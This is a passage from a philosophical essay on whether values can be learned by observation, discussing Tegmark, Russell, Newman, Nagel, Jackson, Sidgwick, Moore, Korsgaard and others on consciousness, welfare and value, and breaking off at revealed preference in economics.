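In "The Mathematical Universe" (2008), the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the distinction between map and territory for one map, a complete description of physical reality. He assumes that an external reality exists completely independently of human beings. A complete description of it should then make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it can't rely on words like "particle" or "ether". He thinks this leaves only a set of abstract things with relations between them, which mathematicians call a structure. If physical reality has exactly the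 same structure as a mathematical object, he says, the two are identical. He concludes that the universe *is* a mathematical structure and that we are parts of it.

The last step is the most doubtful. Three cities and three meals can have the same structure without being the same things. Tegmark can answer that cities and meals differ in other ways, and that a complete description would include those differences, leaving nothing to distinguish the universe from the mathematical structure that matches it. But that assumes that everything about the universe is structural, which his critics deny.

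If Tegmark is right, the complete mathematical description of everything is the one model that is identical to what it models. The straight line through Ding's data would still differ from the curve, and the equation for the drug trial would still contain no pain. Hume's law would also be unaffected. But patients and their pain would be parts of a mathematical structure, so it would be wrong to argue that value can't belong to such a structure merely because equations are abstract.

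### Planets and proteins

Suppose structural realism and Tegmark's hypothesis are both false, and every model differs from reality in all the ways described above. Does it follow that we can't learn about values from observation?

Models of planets also differ from reality, yet we can still learn about planets by observation. Astronomers idealise when they treat a planet as a point. Newton's theory was wrong about Mercury, whose orbit shifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts. A model of the solar system with no term for colour leaves out the fact that Mars is red. In 1846 a model's failure even led astronomers to a new planet. Uranus was not where the model predicted, so Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to explain the difference. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune within a degree of the predicted place.

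Proteins provide a clear case of non-identifiability. To find a protein's shape, crystallographers shine X-rays through a crystal of it and record the resulting pattern of spots. The spots show how strong each scattered wave is but not how the waves line up, and without that information many different arrangements of atoms fit the same pattern. In the 1950s Max Perutz and his colleagues solved this problem for haemoglobin by attaching heavy atoms to the protein and comparing the new pattern with the old one. The finished model shows each atom in an average position, though real atoms are always moving. Chemists use such models to design drugs that fit the protein, some of which are effective.

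The gap between model and reality exists for facts as well as values, so it can't by itself show that values are less knowable than facts. Anyone who says that science gives us knowledge of planets but not of values has to find a difference between the two. A sceptic could instead say that we don't know about planets either, but that would give up the longer argument's first step, that observation gives us objective knowledge.

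He could say that observations can show our models of planets to be wrong, as observations of Mercury did, while nothing can do the same for our opinions about what is valuable. That would be a real difference, and comparing Lonnie's upset stomach with the listener who finds Bach dry gives it some support. But this difference is about how we discover our mistakes, and it would matter just as much if our models were perfect.

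Alternatively, he could say that value lies in something that no model could ever have a term for, however much its maker measures. The obvious candidate is how an experience feels to whoever has it. Crystallographers solved their problem by collecting a new kind of data, so he would have to explain why no new kind of data could help with this one.

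## Do mathematical descriptions leave out conscious experience?

If value depends on experience, and models leave out experience, then models seem to leave out value too. This inference would repair the fourth step of the longer argument. Philosophers use the term phenomenal consciousness for experience as it feels to the one who has it. Their best-known arguments about it concern what it is like to be a bat or to see a ripe tomato, but an older argument applies to everything that physics describes.

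### Elephants and pointer readings

In *The Nature of the Physical World* (1928), the astronomer Arthur Eddington discusses an exam question in which an elephant slides down a grassy hill. An experienced student ignores the elephant and works with a mass of two tons, which is a reading on a weighing machine. The student replaces the hill with an angle of 60 degrees and the soft turf with a coefficient of friction, and the answer is a reading on a watch. Eddington thought that all exact science connects "pointer readings" with other pointer readings in this way, and that scientists learn nothing from it about the inner nature of whatever moves the pointers.

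Bertrand Russell had reached a similar conclusion by thinking about perception. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), he assumes that when two things we perceive differ, their causes differ too. A listener who hears three notes of rising pitch can therefore infer that their causes also come in some order, but not that the causes resemble the sounds in any other way. Russell concluded that we can infer only the structure of the physical world, not the quality of the things in it, and he thought this was why physics is mathematical.

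Neither Eddington nor Russell concluded that experience lies outside the physical world. Eddington said that a physicist who explores a living brain finds only atoms, electrons and fields of force, but that each of us also knows our own brain from the inside. Russell thought our perceptions are events in our heads, and are the only physical events whose quality we know. Their idea survives in Russellian monism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism*, supporters of this theory believe that a single set of properties underlies both consciousness and the basic entities of physics. They still have to explain how the properties of tiny particles could combine to produce an experience such as a headache.

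Physics may describe more than relations. A ball's roundness, for example, seems to belong to the ball alone. Russellian monists can reply that the roundness consists in the distances between the ball's parts. A more radical critic, such as Tegmark, could accept that physics describes only structure and say that there is nothing else to describe. Russellian monists find it hard to believe that relations could exist without things to relate.

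### Newman's objection

Newman (1928) objected to purely structural knowledge in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, a reply to Russell's book. The paper first defines structure precisely. Two sets, each with a relation among its members, have the same structure if we can pair off their members so that the first relation holds between two members of the first set exactly when the second relation holds between their partners.

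Suppose Ann knows Bill, Bill knows Cara, Cara knows Dan and Dan knows Ann, but Ann has never met Cara and Bill has never met Dan. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between each pair who know each other, we get a ring. The drawing has the same structure as the group, though it is made of dots and lines rather than people who know each other.

Suppose someone tells us only that *some* relation among four people forms a ring. Four people make six pairs, and a relation that works in both directions either holds or doesn't hold for each pair, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible relations, three of which are rings. We can define a ring by listing its four pairs, even if the people are strangers, and we could do the same with four spoons. So we have learned only how many people there are, which is all we needed observation to discover, as *Is Structure Not Enough* explains in restating Newman's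 argument.

Newman answered the objection that a mere list of pairs isn't a real relation, and his answer also works for the ring. If we label Ann and Cara *a* and *b*, and Bill and Dan α and β, then "has a label from a different alphabet" is a real relation that holds between exactly the pairs in the ring. This relation is trivial, but to rule it out we would have to know which relations are important, and we can't learn that from a description of structure.

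Newman concluded that Russell had to allow direct knowledge of at least one relation, roughly two events being next to each other in space and time. That made it hard to see why we couldn't know other things directly too. Russell replied in a letter of April 1928. Landini (2018), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text, which makes it harder to tell how Russell saw the objection.

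The objection is a problem for anyone who argues that science can't tell us about experience because it gives us only structure. If science strictly gave us only structure, we could learn almost nothing from it about planets either. Once we are allowed to know what the terms in a model stand for, the argument no longer gives a reason to exclude experience. We can learn something about pain from the drug trial's equation, R = a − 2d, because we know that R is an average of pain ratings and we know what pain is.

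Most of us know what pain is because we have felt it. Nagel and Jackson argue that no scientific description could have taught us this.

### Nagel's bat

Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, holds that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. Many bats find their way by making high-pitched calls and listening for the echoes. We can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in our mouths, but this tells us only what it would be like for *us* to behave like bats. Nagel wants to know what it is like for the bat. His argument is roughly this:

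1. There is something it is like for a bat to perceive by echoes.
2. Only a creature whose point of view is similar enough to the bat's can understand what this is like.
3. Any intelligent creature can in principle understand an objective physical description, whatever its own point of view.
4. So no objective physical description conveys what it is like for a bat to perceive by echoes.

Nagel doesn't think the successes of science elsewhere give us much reason to doubt this. When scientists explained lightning as an electrical discharge, they could set aside how the flash looks to human eyes, so an alien without eyes could understand the explanation. But if scientists set aside how an experience seems to the creature that has it, they leave out what they were trying to explain.

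The second premise is the most open to question, because "similar enough" is vague. We might learn a good deal from a detailed study of bats, for example that their experience of shapes is in some ways more like our seeing than our hearing. Nagel hoped that people would develop better ways of describing experience to those who can't have it. He thought that we don't yet understand how physicalism, the view that everything is physical, could be true, but he didn't say that it was false.

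### Jackson's Mary

Russell noted that "a blind man can know the whole of physics" without knowing everything a sighted man knows. In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson used a similar idea to argue that physicalism is false.

One of Jackson's examples is Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles. In the version in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture handout, Fred calls their colours "red1" and "red2" and says they look as different to him as yellow does from blue. Jackson argues that we could find out everything physical about Fred's eyes and brain and still not know what he sees.

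The more famous example is Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. In *What Mary Didn't Know*, Jackson (1986) describes her as educated through black-and-white books and lectures on black-and-white television. She learns every physical fact about colour vision. Jackson uses "physical" broadly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, Mary knows everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and everything this implies about causes and functions. Then she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

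1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about human colour vision.
2. When she sees the tomato, she learns a fact about human colour vision, namely what it is like to see red.
3. She can't learn a fact that she already knows.
4. So at least one fact about human colour vision is not physical.
5. So physicalism is false.

*Frank Jackson, Latter Day Physicalist*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that more than a thousand papers have been published on what Mary knew. Most critics accept that something happens to her when she sees the tomato but deny that she learns a new fact.

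David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow argued that Mary gains the ability to imagine, remember and recognise red, much as someone who has read every book about cycling gains an ability by learning to ride. This is plausible but may be incomplete, because Mary might also think, "So this is what other people have been seeing all along." That thought seems to be true or false, which an ability cannot be.

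Others say that Mary learns an old fact under a new concept. A chemist who knew only formulas could know that a glass contained H2O and later learn to think of the same fact as the glass containing water. Similarly, Mary already knew the fact about the brain that she now thinks of as "seeing red". But the chemist's new concept comes with further information, such as that the stuff is clear and good to drink. If Mary's new concept comes with information about how red looks, Jackson will say that this was the fact she was missing. His opponents answer that some concepts pick out an experience directly, without describing it.

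Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish take the more drastic view that experience as many philosophers describe it, with private qualities that no science could capture, is an illusion. They accept that people see tomatoes and suffer from headaches, but deny that seeing and suffering involve such qualities, and they hope to explain why we are so strongly inclined to believe in them. Eddington dismissed a simpler version of this idea as folly on the grounds that thought is the most certain thing we know, but we can be certain that our head hurts and still be wrong about what the hurting consists in.

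Another reply, from Russellian monists, is that if Mary's lectures covered only structure, she didn't know all the physical facts, so the first premise is false. Critics ask why the lectures couldn't have covered the remaining facts. One answer is that nobody can fully state those facts in scientific language.

Jackson later rejected his conclusion and became a physicalist. In 1982 he had held that the qualities of experience have no effects on the physical world. If that were true, the redness of Mary's new experience couldn't make her say "So that's what red is like!", because her saying it is a physical event. He came to think that her strong impression of learning a new fact about the world is mistaken.

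All these philosophers can accept that reading a description of an experience doesn't give you the experience. They disagree about whether the reader is missing a *fact*. So a defender of the longer argument is fairly safe if he claims only that no model contains the feeling of pain.

### How we know that other people are in pain

Eddington compared the symbols of physics with a college bursar's accounts, which are nothing like the life of the college. But an auditor may learn from the accounts that the college has been drinking less wine. A description can be evidence of something it doesn't contain, and we usually learn about other people's pain from evidence of this kind.

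In the drug trial, the evidence is the number a patient circles. A nurse can't ask a newborn baby to do this, but she can watch its face, listen to it cry and measure its pulse. Some patients understate their pain, others exaggerate it, and fear can also make a pulse race. Because each kind of evidence has different faults, one can help to correct another.

Suppose 50 of the 100 patients on a ward are in severe pain. Of these, 40 circle seven or higher on a pain scale, and so do 5 of the other 50. If we know only that a patient circled seven or higher, the probability that she is in severe pain is 40/45, or about 89 per cent. This calculation does not contain the experience of pain, but it gives the nurse a good reason to fetch painkillers.

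A sceptic will ask where the 80 per cent came from, since nobody has compared another person's rating with the feeling itself. Russell suggested that physics would need a "dictionary" matching mental events to events in the brain. Each of us can compile part of it from our own experience, but we can't check directly that it is right for anyone else. Russell thought that, as far as physics can show, two events could have the same structure and the same place in a chain of causes but differ in quality. For example, red might look to you the way green looks to me.

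The sceptic can go further by appealing to what philosophers call "zombies", imaginary creatures that are physically exactly like people but have no experience. If every patient but you were a zombie, the others would still circle the same numbers, wince in the same way and produce the same brain scans. This is an especially hard case of non-identifiability, because no new measurement would show whether the other patients were conscious or zombies. So the sceptic can explain why new data couldn't help here, even though it helped the crystallographers.

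A similar problem arises for planets. The hypothesis that Mars vanishes whenever nobody is observing it, directly or through its effects, predicts everything that astronomers see. Newman mentions theories of how the solar system formed, an event that apparently no one witnessed. Someone who believes only in what people perceive would have to suppose that the clues astronomers found were there only to mislead them. Astronomers reject such hypotheses because the ordinary explanation is better, not because observations refute them. We can reject the zombie hypothesis on similar grounds, and anyone who denies this will have to give up knowledge of planets too.

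Russell gave the highest grade of certainty to his own perceptions, the second to other people's and the third to physical events that nobody perceives. Eddington was less sure of other minds than of his own, but he accepted them "on fairly plausible evidence".

The evidence gets weaker as creatures become less like us. Russell gave the second grade only to the perceptions of those who can communicate with us, directly or indirectly, or who closely resemble those who can. Nagel thought it reasonable to believe that bats feel some kind of pain, fear and hunger, though we can't imagine exactly what these are like for them. So we can have evidence that an animal is suffering without knowing what its suffering is like. Its severity may be much harder to judge. Even when two people both circle a seven on a pain scale, it is hard to know whether one hurts more.

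Reports could also be evidence of pain on Jackson's original view, in which the feeling of pain has no effects. The feeling wouldn't cause the patient to circle a seven, but the same brain state could cause both the feeling and the circling. The circled seven would then be evidence of the feeling, as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm.

Some people are born unable to feel pain. Suppose one of them becomes a doctor and runs the drug trial. She doesn't know what pain is like, so if the badness of pain depends on how it feels, she has never experienced what makes it bad. But she can still find out which patients are in pain, how much they mind it, which drugs relieve it, and what patients would give up to be rid of it.

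She still needs the premise that doctors should relieve pain. Feeling pain herself wouldn't necessarily convince her of it, since the colleague who thinks pain builds character may have had terrible headaches all his life.

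## Is anything valuable apart from conscious living beings?

If nobody had ever felt pain, there would be nothing good about a painkiller. Examples like this seem to support the third step of the longer argument, that value exists only relative to conscious living beings. This claim could mean any of four things, and what we can learn about value by observation depends partly on which of them is true.

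### Four claims in one slogan

Each claim below comes with a case that would refute it, provided we accept the description of the case.

| Claim | A case that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Nothing has value unless someone values it. | Iodine in the soil is good for the children of a village where nobody has heard of iodine. |
| Nothing is good unless it is good for some being. | A beautiful planet that nobody will ever see is better than an ugly one. |
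| Only experiences have final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. | A man is worse off because his wife deceives him, though he never finds out and never feels any different. |
| Nothing has value except for living things. | A conscious machine that isn't alive enjoys music. |

We can accept one of these cases and reject the others. The iodine is good for the children, so it counts only against the idea that value needs someone who values. The deception is bad for the husband, although it doesn't change his experience. The machine's enjoyment is an experience, and presumably good for the machine, so that case lacks only life. The planet is the most radical case, because it would refute all four claims if nothing lives there.

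People can also value something that is good for nobody. A dying woman might want a waterfall to go on falling after every creature on earth is dead. If her wanting this is enough to make it valuable, then something can have value without benefiting anyone, though it still needs someone to value it.

Harris holds that values are facts about the well-being of conscious creatures, which implies that whatever is good is good for some conscious creature. Things other than experiences could still matter on this view, since a person's well-being might include not being deceived.

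### A world without feeling

William James, in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life* (1891), asks us to imagine a world that contains only physical and chemical facts, with no God or interested spectator. He thinks it would make no sense to call one state of that world better than another, because "betterness is not a physical relation". One event might be good for producing a second event, but nothing in such a world demands the second event either.

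James then adds a single being who can feel. Whatever this being feels to be good *is* good, because the universe contains no other standard. He can't be mistaken, and his only possible problem is conflict among his own ideals. If James adds a second being and the two ignore each other, the same thing may be good by one's standard and bad by the other's, and nothing makes either right.

When demands conflict, a philosopher will want to know which ought to give way. James answers that an obligation exists wherever someone makes a claim, and nowhere else. He argues that even the slightest demand of the weakest creature ought to be satisfied, and that the only possible proof otherwise would be that another creature demands the opposite. Even God's demands, on his view, would outweigh ours only because they were greater in amount. So a universe containing only a rock and two people on it who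 loved each other would still have real goods, evils and obligations.

James accepts a claim much like the longer argument's third step, and it leads him away from the fifth. Demands are facts about creatures' minds, so if obligations come from demands, we can learn what our obligations are by finding out what creatures demand. James thought that ethics, like physics, would have no final truth until the last man had "had his experience and said his say".

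To get from demands to obligations, James needs the premise that every demand creates some obligation, and he supports it only by challenging us to prove otherwise. If a torturer wants to hear his victim scream, James has to say that this gives us *some* obligation to let him, though the victim's much stronger wish outweighs it. Many people would say it gives us none. Earlier in the lecture, James imagines millions of people living in permanent happiness on condition that one lost soul suffers lonely torture. He says we would immediately feel how hideous it would be to accept such a bargain. But if obligations depend on the amount of desire behind them, it is hard to see why the desires of the millions shouldn't outweigh those of the one who suffers.

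The solitary being could probably also be mistaken. Suppose he is Railton's dehydrated traveller, Lonnie, alone in the universe with his glass of milk. On James's account, the milk was good until it made Lonnie ill and he changed his mind. Lonnie would more naturally say that it was bad for him all along and that he hadn't known. So James gives a reason to think that value needs someone who can feel, but no reason to think that it needs that person's approval.

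### Sidgwick on experience

Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, held that nothing seems good unless it is related to "some consciousness or feeling". He then argued that the only ultimate good is desirable consciousness, by which he meant happiness.

Sidgwick reaches this conclusion by elimination. He argues that the processes that keep a body alive, considered only as movements of particles, are neither good nor bad. Life isn't good in itself either, because if all life were as painful as the worst parts of it, anything that tended to preserve it would be bad. We think it good to keep people alive because we assume that their lives contain, on the whole, experiences worth having.

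Truth and freedom are harder to eliminate. Some people would rather know a painful truth than believe a comforting fiction, and some would rather be poor and free than be well-kept slaves. Sidgwick accepts that they want more than the pleasant feeling of knowing or of being free. Suppose a man gives up his comfort for what he takes to be the truth, and then learns that it was false. He will think he chose wrongly, because he wanted a relation between his mind and the world. If he had only wanted a certain state of mind, the discovery wouldn't matter, because he had that state of mind.

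This seems a strong argument against the claim that only experiences have final value. Sidgwick answers that when we reflect calmly, we can justify the importance of truth or freedom only by its contribution to the happiness of sentient beings. He adds that people honour such things roughly in proportion to the happiness they produce. They admire a science more once it has proved useful, and in the dispute over experiments on live animals, both sides argued mostly about the benefits and the suffering. Sidgwick could also explain why people care about truth for its own sake, since people who think only about their own happiness tend not to achieve it. And if truth, beauty and happiness were all ultimate goods, we would need a way to compare them, and he had failed to find one.

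The last point shows that it would be convenient if happiness were the only ultimate good, not that it is. Moore identified another problem with Sidgwick's appeal to calm reflection. Sidgwick separates knowing the truth from the feelings that go with it, finds that the knowledge has no value by itself, and concludes that all the value was in the feelings. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore argues that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose that looking at a painting without feeling anything is worth 0, and a pleasure directed at nothing in particular is worth 1. Enjoying the painting might still be worth 10. The extra 9 depends on the pleasure but isn't part of the pleasure's own value.

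If Moore is right, there may be no value without experience even though experiences aren't the only things that matter.

### Good for whom?

Sidgwick wanted us to aim at the greatest total happiness, whoever has it. Christine Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, holds that such totals have no value, because everything good must be good for someone. She calls value "tethered" to the creatures for whom things are good. In *Animal Selves and the Good*, she points out that what is good for me added to what is good for you is not necessarily good for anyone. The two doctors discussed earlier disagreed about whether to give the painkiller to thirty people with headaches or one with severe burns. On her view, one result is better for the thirty and the other is better for the one, but neither is simply better. The doctors still have to decide what to do, but they can't settle it by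 finding out which result contains more good.

Korsgaard's account of where value comes from begins with Aristotle's idea that a thing is good when it can perform its function.

1. A good knife is sharp, because its function is to cut. So a whetstone is good for the knife, though not from the knife's point of view, since it hasn't got one.
2. A living thing has the function of keeping itself and its kind in existence. Rain is good for a plant in the same sense in which the whetstone is good for the knife, except that a plant looks after itself and a knife doesn't.
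3. An animal looks after itself by perceiving the world and acting on what it perceives. To do this, it has to find some things attractive and others repellent.
4. So an animal pursues what keeps it functioning as a goal of its own. In this way, she says, final goods came into the world when animals evolved.

On this account, pleasure is a way of perceiving the good rather than the good itself, though enjoying the right things is also part of an animal's good. Perceptions can be wrong, so an animal can make a kind of mistake about its good that was impossible for the being in James's moral solitude. For example, people evolved to crave salt and fat because food was sometimes scarce. Korsgaard says those cravings no longer serve our good where food is never scarce.

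One objection is that evolution has no purposes, so organisms don't really have functions. Another is that most animals age and die, which is odd if their function is to maintain themselves. Korsgaard replies that functions exist from a point of view. When animals became conscious, each acquired a self with which it identifies, and what supports that self is good for the animal. Ageing isn't good for the individual animal, even if it is good for the species.

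The account works best for needs like water and warmth. It is less clear that a woman who doesn't want children functions less well than her sister who has three. Korsgaard says that human functioning involves more than survival and reproduction, because it also includes maintaining the roles and commitments that make us who we are. That makes the account more believable, but it also means a biologist can tell us less about what is good for a person.

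Korsgaard denies that tethered value is merely relative. If everyone who can think about value had reason to want a creature to get what is good for it, then its getting that would be good absolutely, because there is "no difference between being absolute and being relative to everyone". She admits that it is hard to explain how this could be true, and leaves the explanation for her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She thinks her view does rule out one popular kind of absolute value. If nothing matters without mattering to someone, it makes almost no sense to say that human beings matter more than other animals. To show that they do, we would have to show that what is good for us matters more even from the other animals' points of view.

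### Two worlds that nobody sees

Moore thought in 1903 that something could be good without being good for anyone. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica*, he quotes Sidgwick's remark that no one would think it rational to aim at producing beauty in nature that no human being could ever contemplate. Moore disagrees. He asks us to imagine two worlds that no human being has ever seen or can ever see. One is as beautiful as possible, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and whatever else we most admire, and the other is the ugliest possible, "simply one heap of filth". Moore thinks it better that the beautiful world should exist, and that it would be our duty to bring it about if we could do nothing more worthwhile.

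Even then, Moore says in *The Ideal* that the value of unseen beauty is negligible compared with that of being conscious of beauty. He later gave up the view that unseen beauty has any value, a change Roger Lamb traces in *The Last Man* (2018). In *Ethics* (1912), Moore wrote that it "does seem as if" nothing can be intrinsically good unless it contains some feeling and some other form of consciousness as well. By 1942 he held more definitely that no state of affairs can be good unless somebody is having some experience. But he did not conclude that value depends on anyone's attitudes. In *Ethics* he also denied that to call something good is to say that any being likes, wants or approves of it.

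A common reply to Moore's two worlds is that we judge them as if we were observing them. Moore tells us that nobody will ever see them, but his descriptions make us picture them, and we prefer the one that is nicer to picture. James had similarly warned twelve years earlier that when we compare two lifeless worlds, we must leave out the philosopher's own interests, since the philosopher is a "mental fact" and the worlds are supposed to contain none.

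The charge is too quick if it denies that we can think about an unseen world without putting an observer in it. Le Verrier thought about Neptune before anyone had knowingly seen it, and geologists think about the earth before there was life. The charge is more serious if it is about where our preference comes from. Moore's ugly world contains everything that is most disgusting *to us*. Our disgust at filth probably evolved because filth makes people ill, and there is nobody in that world to become ill. A dung beetle, if it could compare the two worlds, might prefer the ugly one.

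This makes our reaction weak evidence that one world is better, because we would have it whether or not unseen beauty had any value, but it doesn't prove that the worlds are equally good. Harman made the same point about the burning cat. The problem is worse here, because people who see the cat can ask how much it suffers, whereas nothing that could happen in Moore's worlds would matter to anyone there.

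### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley devised an example about right and wrong as well as better and worse. The last person alive after the collapse of civilisation kills every living thing he can, plant or animal, as painlessly as possible. Routley found in much Western ethics the principle that people may do as they wish provided they don't harm others and aren't likely to harm themselves irreparably. He thought the killing was plainly wrong, but the principle allows it if "others" means other people or if painless killing doesn't count as harm.

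Lamb points out that Routley meant only to refute this principle. Routley's original paper doesn't argue that living things have value for their own sake, although many later readers took that to be the lesson. We might condemn the last man for his motives instead, since he seems to be destroying things for the sake of it. Routley therefore added a second example. A large population learns that radiation has made it impossible for anyone to have children. These last people humanely kill all the wild animals and fish, farm every field intensively and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. They may do so to meet reasonable needs, or to keep busy so that they don't worry too much about dying out. Routley thought they too behaved badly.

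The example has limited use as a test of the four claims because both the last man and the last people kill animals. A painless death can be bad for an animal that would have had a good life, so Korsgaard can condemn the killing and still hold that everything good is good for someone. A better test would use two other cases, one in which the last man cuts down a forest with no animals in it and one in which he smashes a cave full of crystals. If we still think he does wrong in the forest, we may believe that things can be good or bad for beings that aren't conscious. We have to choose between blaming his character and believing in value that isn't value for anyone only if we object to what he does in the cave. Many people will probably disapprove less in the forest case than in the original, and less still in the cave case.

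Stanley Benn, a colleague of Routley's, tried a version with works of art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, people who cared about art would think it an additional loss if some great paintings perished at the same time. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Don Mannison, another early critic, asked what we could say to people who don't share such intuitions. He thought a survey of people's reactions wouldn't help, because we would need to show that one reaction was *correct*. That is a fair demand, but it also applies to Mannison's own view that a world without valuers is a world without values.

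### Reasons to value

Robin Attfield (2001), in *Postmodernism, Value and Objectivity*, defends objective value without relying on a world that nobody sees. He says something has intrinsic value if there is reason to desire, cherish or foster it because of its own nature and not for the sake of anything else.

He adapts an argument of Aristotle's to show that something has such value. If a thing is valuable only as a means, it gets its value from something else. That may also be only a means, but the series can't go on for ever, because then nothing would give value to any of its members. So if anything is valuable as a means, something is valuable for its own sake, and almost everyone thinks that breathing, at least, is valuable as a means.

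One objection is that valuable things could perhaps support each other's value in a circle, just as the words in a dictionary explain each other although none gets its meaning from outside it. Attfield replies that a dictionary helps us only because we already understand some of its words. Someone who knew no English could read a whole English dictionary without learning what any word means.

The argument shows that the series must stop somewhere, but not that it stops at something objective. Suppose a patient takes a pill to relieve her headache and wants relief for its own sake. A subjectivist can say that relief is valuable because she wants it, and that the series stops there. Attfield answers that what someone values is different from what there is reason to value. Nearly everybody thinks suffering gives people a reason to act, and it would be strange if it gave them none until somebody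 decided to care about it. This is plausible, but it appeals to what we ordinarily mean by "valuable". J. L. Mackie, whom Attfield is answering, agreed that people talk as if there were objective values, but thought they were all mistaken.

Attfield's examples of intrinsic value include pleasure, autonomy, well-being and the development of a creature's essential capacities, but not unseen beauty. He thinks a beautiful scene is valuable because it makes appreciation possible. So he can say that value is objective and still agree with much of the longer argument's third step, though he rejects the idea that things have value because someone values them.

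### Alive but not conscious

The slogan refers to beings that are both conscious and living. Every conscious being we know of is alive, so we rarely have to ask whether consciousness or life is what matters.

Paul Taylor argued in *Respect for Nature* (1986) that life is enough for a being to have a good of its own. Scattering a pile of sand doesn't harm the sand, but crushing a tree's roots harms the tree, even if the tree feels nothing and nobody owns it. Its growth, healing and reproduction all tend to keep it and its kind going, and a botanist can tell us what helps or hinders them. Korsgaard would say that this is only the kind of "good for" that applies to a whetstone. Taylor thought we ought to respect the tree's good, but he didn't think this followed from the botany. Saying that a tree has a good of its own only describes the tree, so he argued separately for the moral attitude that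 we should care about that good.

In "The Objectivist Ethics" (1961), Ayn Rand claims that only living things can have values, because only they constantly face the alternative of existing or not existing. She imagines an immortal robot that moves and acts but cannot be damaged or changed in any way. It would have nothing to gain or lose, so it could have no values. She concludes that an organism's own life is its ultimate value, and that what a living thing is determines what it ought to do.

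Robert Nozick criticised this argument in "On the Randian Argument" (1971). Even if only living things can have values, it doesn't follow that life is a value, let alone the ultimate one. A condition of having something good need not be good itself. For example, nobody can recover from malaria without having had it, but that doesn't make malaria worth having. A person could also value things she would give up her life for, and Rand's premise doesn't show that she would be mistaken.

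The robot also differs from us in two ways. It can't die, and since nothing can affect it, it presumably can't feel anything either. Suppose we keep it indestructible but let it feel agony whenever it rains. It would then seem to have something to lose, even though it still can't die. So the original robot may lack values because it has no feelings, not because it can't die.

### Does welfare require consciousness?

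Many philosophers assume that nothing can be good or bad for a being that could never be conscious. Gwen Bradford, in "Consciousness and Welfare Subjectivity" (2023), asks what justifies this assumption. A hedonist has an answer, since pleasure and pain are experiences. But many non-hedonists believe that knowledge and achievement are good for people and that experience is no part of what makes them good. If they are right, it seems arbitrary to say that knowledge and achievement can benefit only a being capable of experience.

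Andrew Lee defends the assumption in "Consciousness Makes Things Matter". He distinguishes what makes a being capable of faring well or badly from what its faring well consists in. Consciousness might be necessary for the first without being the whole of the second. On this view, the deceived husband is conscious, so things can go badly for him, including his marriage, whether or not he notices. But Bradford can still ask why a being must be conscious to fare well or badly.

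François Kammerer thinks philosophers give consciousness too much importance. In "Ethics Without Sentience" (2022), he argues that if the mind is entirely physical, phenomenal consciousness probably has no special moral importance. Experience seems to matter so much largely because, from the inside, it seems quite different from everything else in nature. If physicalism is true, that impression is misleading, so we shouldn't base our ethics on it. A defender of consciousness can reply that we don't need a theory of what pain is to know that it is bad, since the sufferer wants it to stop whether or not it is physical.

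The dispute has practical consequences for artificial systems. In "AI Wellbeing" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini consider programs that combine a language model with a written record of observations and plans, which the programs consult and revise as they act. They argue that such programs have beliefs and desires according to some leading theories of the mind, and that some leading theories of well-being hold that it is good for a being to get what it desires. Together these theories imply that some existing programs can fare well or badly, even if they feel nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claim only that this is likely enough to take seriously.

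Someone who finds the conclusion absurd could reject one of the theories or side with Lee. But on Lee's view, the welfare of such programs would depend on whether they are conscious, which is very hard to find out. A patient's report of a headache is good evidence that she has one, but a language model learned from text by people who have headaches, so it could produce the same sentence without having one.

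### What poisons a dog

Even if value exists only relative to some being, it doesn't follow that value is subjective or that nobody can know about it, though many people draw that conclusion. Whether something is poisonous also depends on the organism, and nothing would be poisonous if there were no organisms. A bar of dark chocolate is a snack for a woman but can kill her terrier, because dogs break down theobromine, one of its ingredients, much more slowly than people do.

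Vets discovered that chocolate poisons dogs, and they could have been wrong about it. It would still be true if every vet denied it, and it is true even though most dogs like chocolate. The fact is about a relation between chocolate and dogs, just as the fact that Dresden is east of Paris is about a relation between two cities.

Some facts that are relative to a being depend on its mind, as a patient's pain does, but are not a matter of opinion for everyone else. So even if James is right that things are good only because someone feels them to be good, it is a fact that the person feels this way, and others may be able to discover it.

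The comparison is limited because vets agree about what counts as poisoning, since they agree that convulsions and death are damage. Sidgwick, Korsgaard and Taylor disagree about what makes something good for a creature. Sidgwick thinks it depends on how the creature feels, Korsgaard on how well its conscious self functions, and Taylor on how well it lives, whether or not it is conscious. Once we choose a standard, we can investigate what meets it, much as vets investigate chocolate, but observing the terrier won't tell us which standard to choose. All three standards imply that chocolate is bad for the terrier, but a neighbour who hates the dog can accept this and still leave chocolate out for it to find.

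## Do people's choices show what they value?

A terrier would eat chocolate given the chance, which shows what it wants to eat but not what is good for it. People usually know more than a dog does about what they are choosing, and many economists treat people's choices as the best evidence of what they value. A preference inferred from choices alone is called a revealed preference. If choices do reveal what people value, we can learn about values, in at least one sense of the word, by observing what people choose.

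### Samuelson's shopper

Economists once largely agreed that people choose whatever they expect to give them most pleasure, but nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto argued that economists should ask only which of two things a person prefers, not by how much. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed going further by "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis" and defining preferences by choices, with no reference to anyone's mental states (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Preferences*, 2006).

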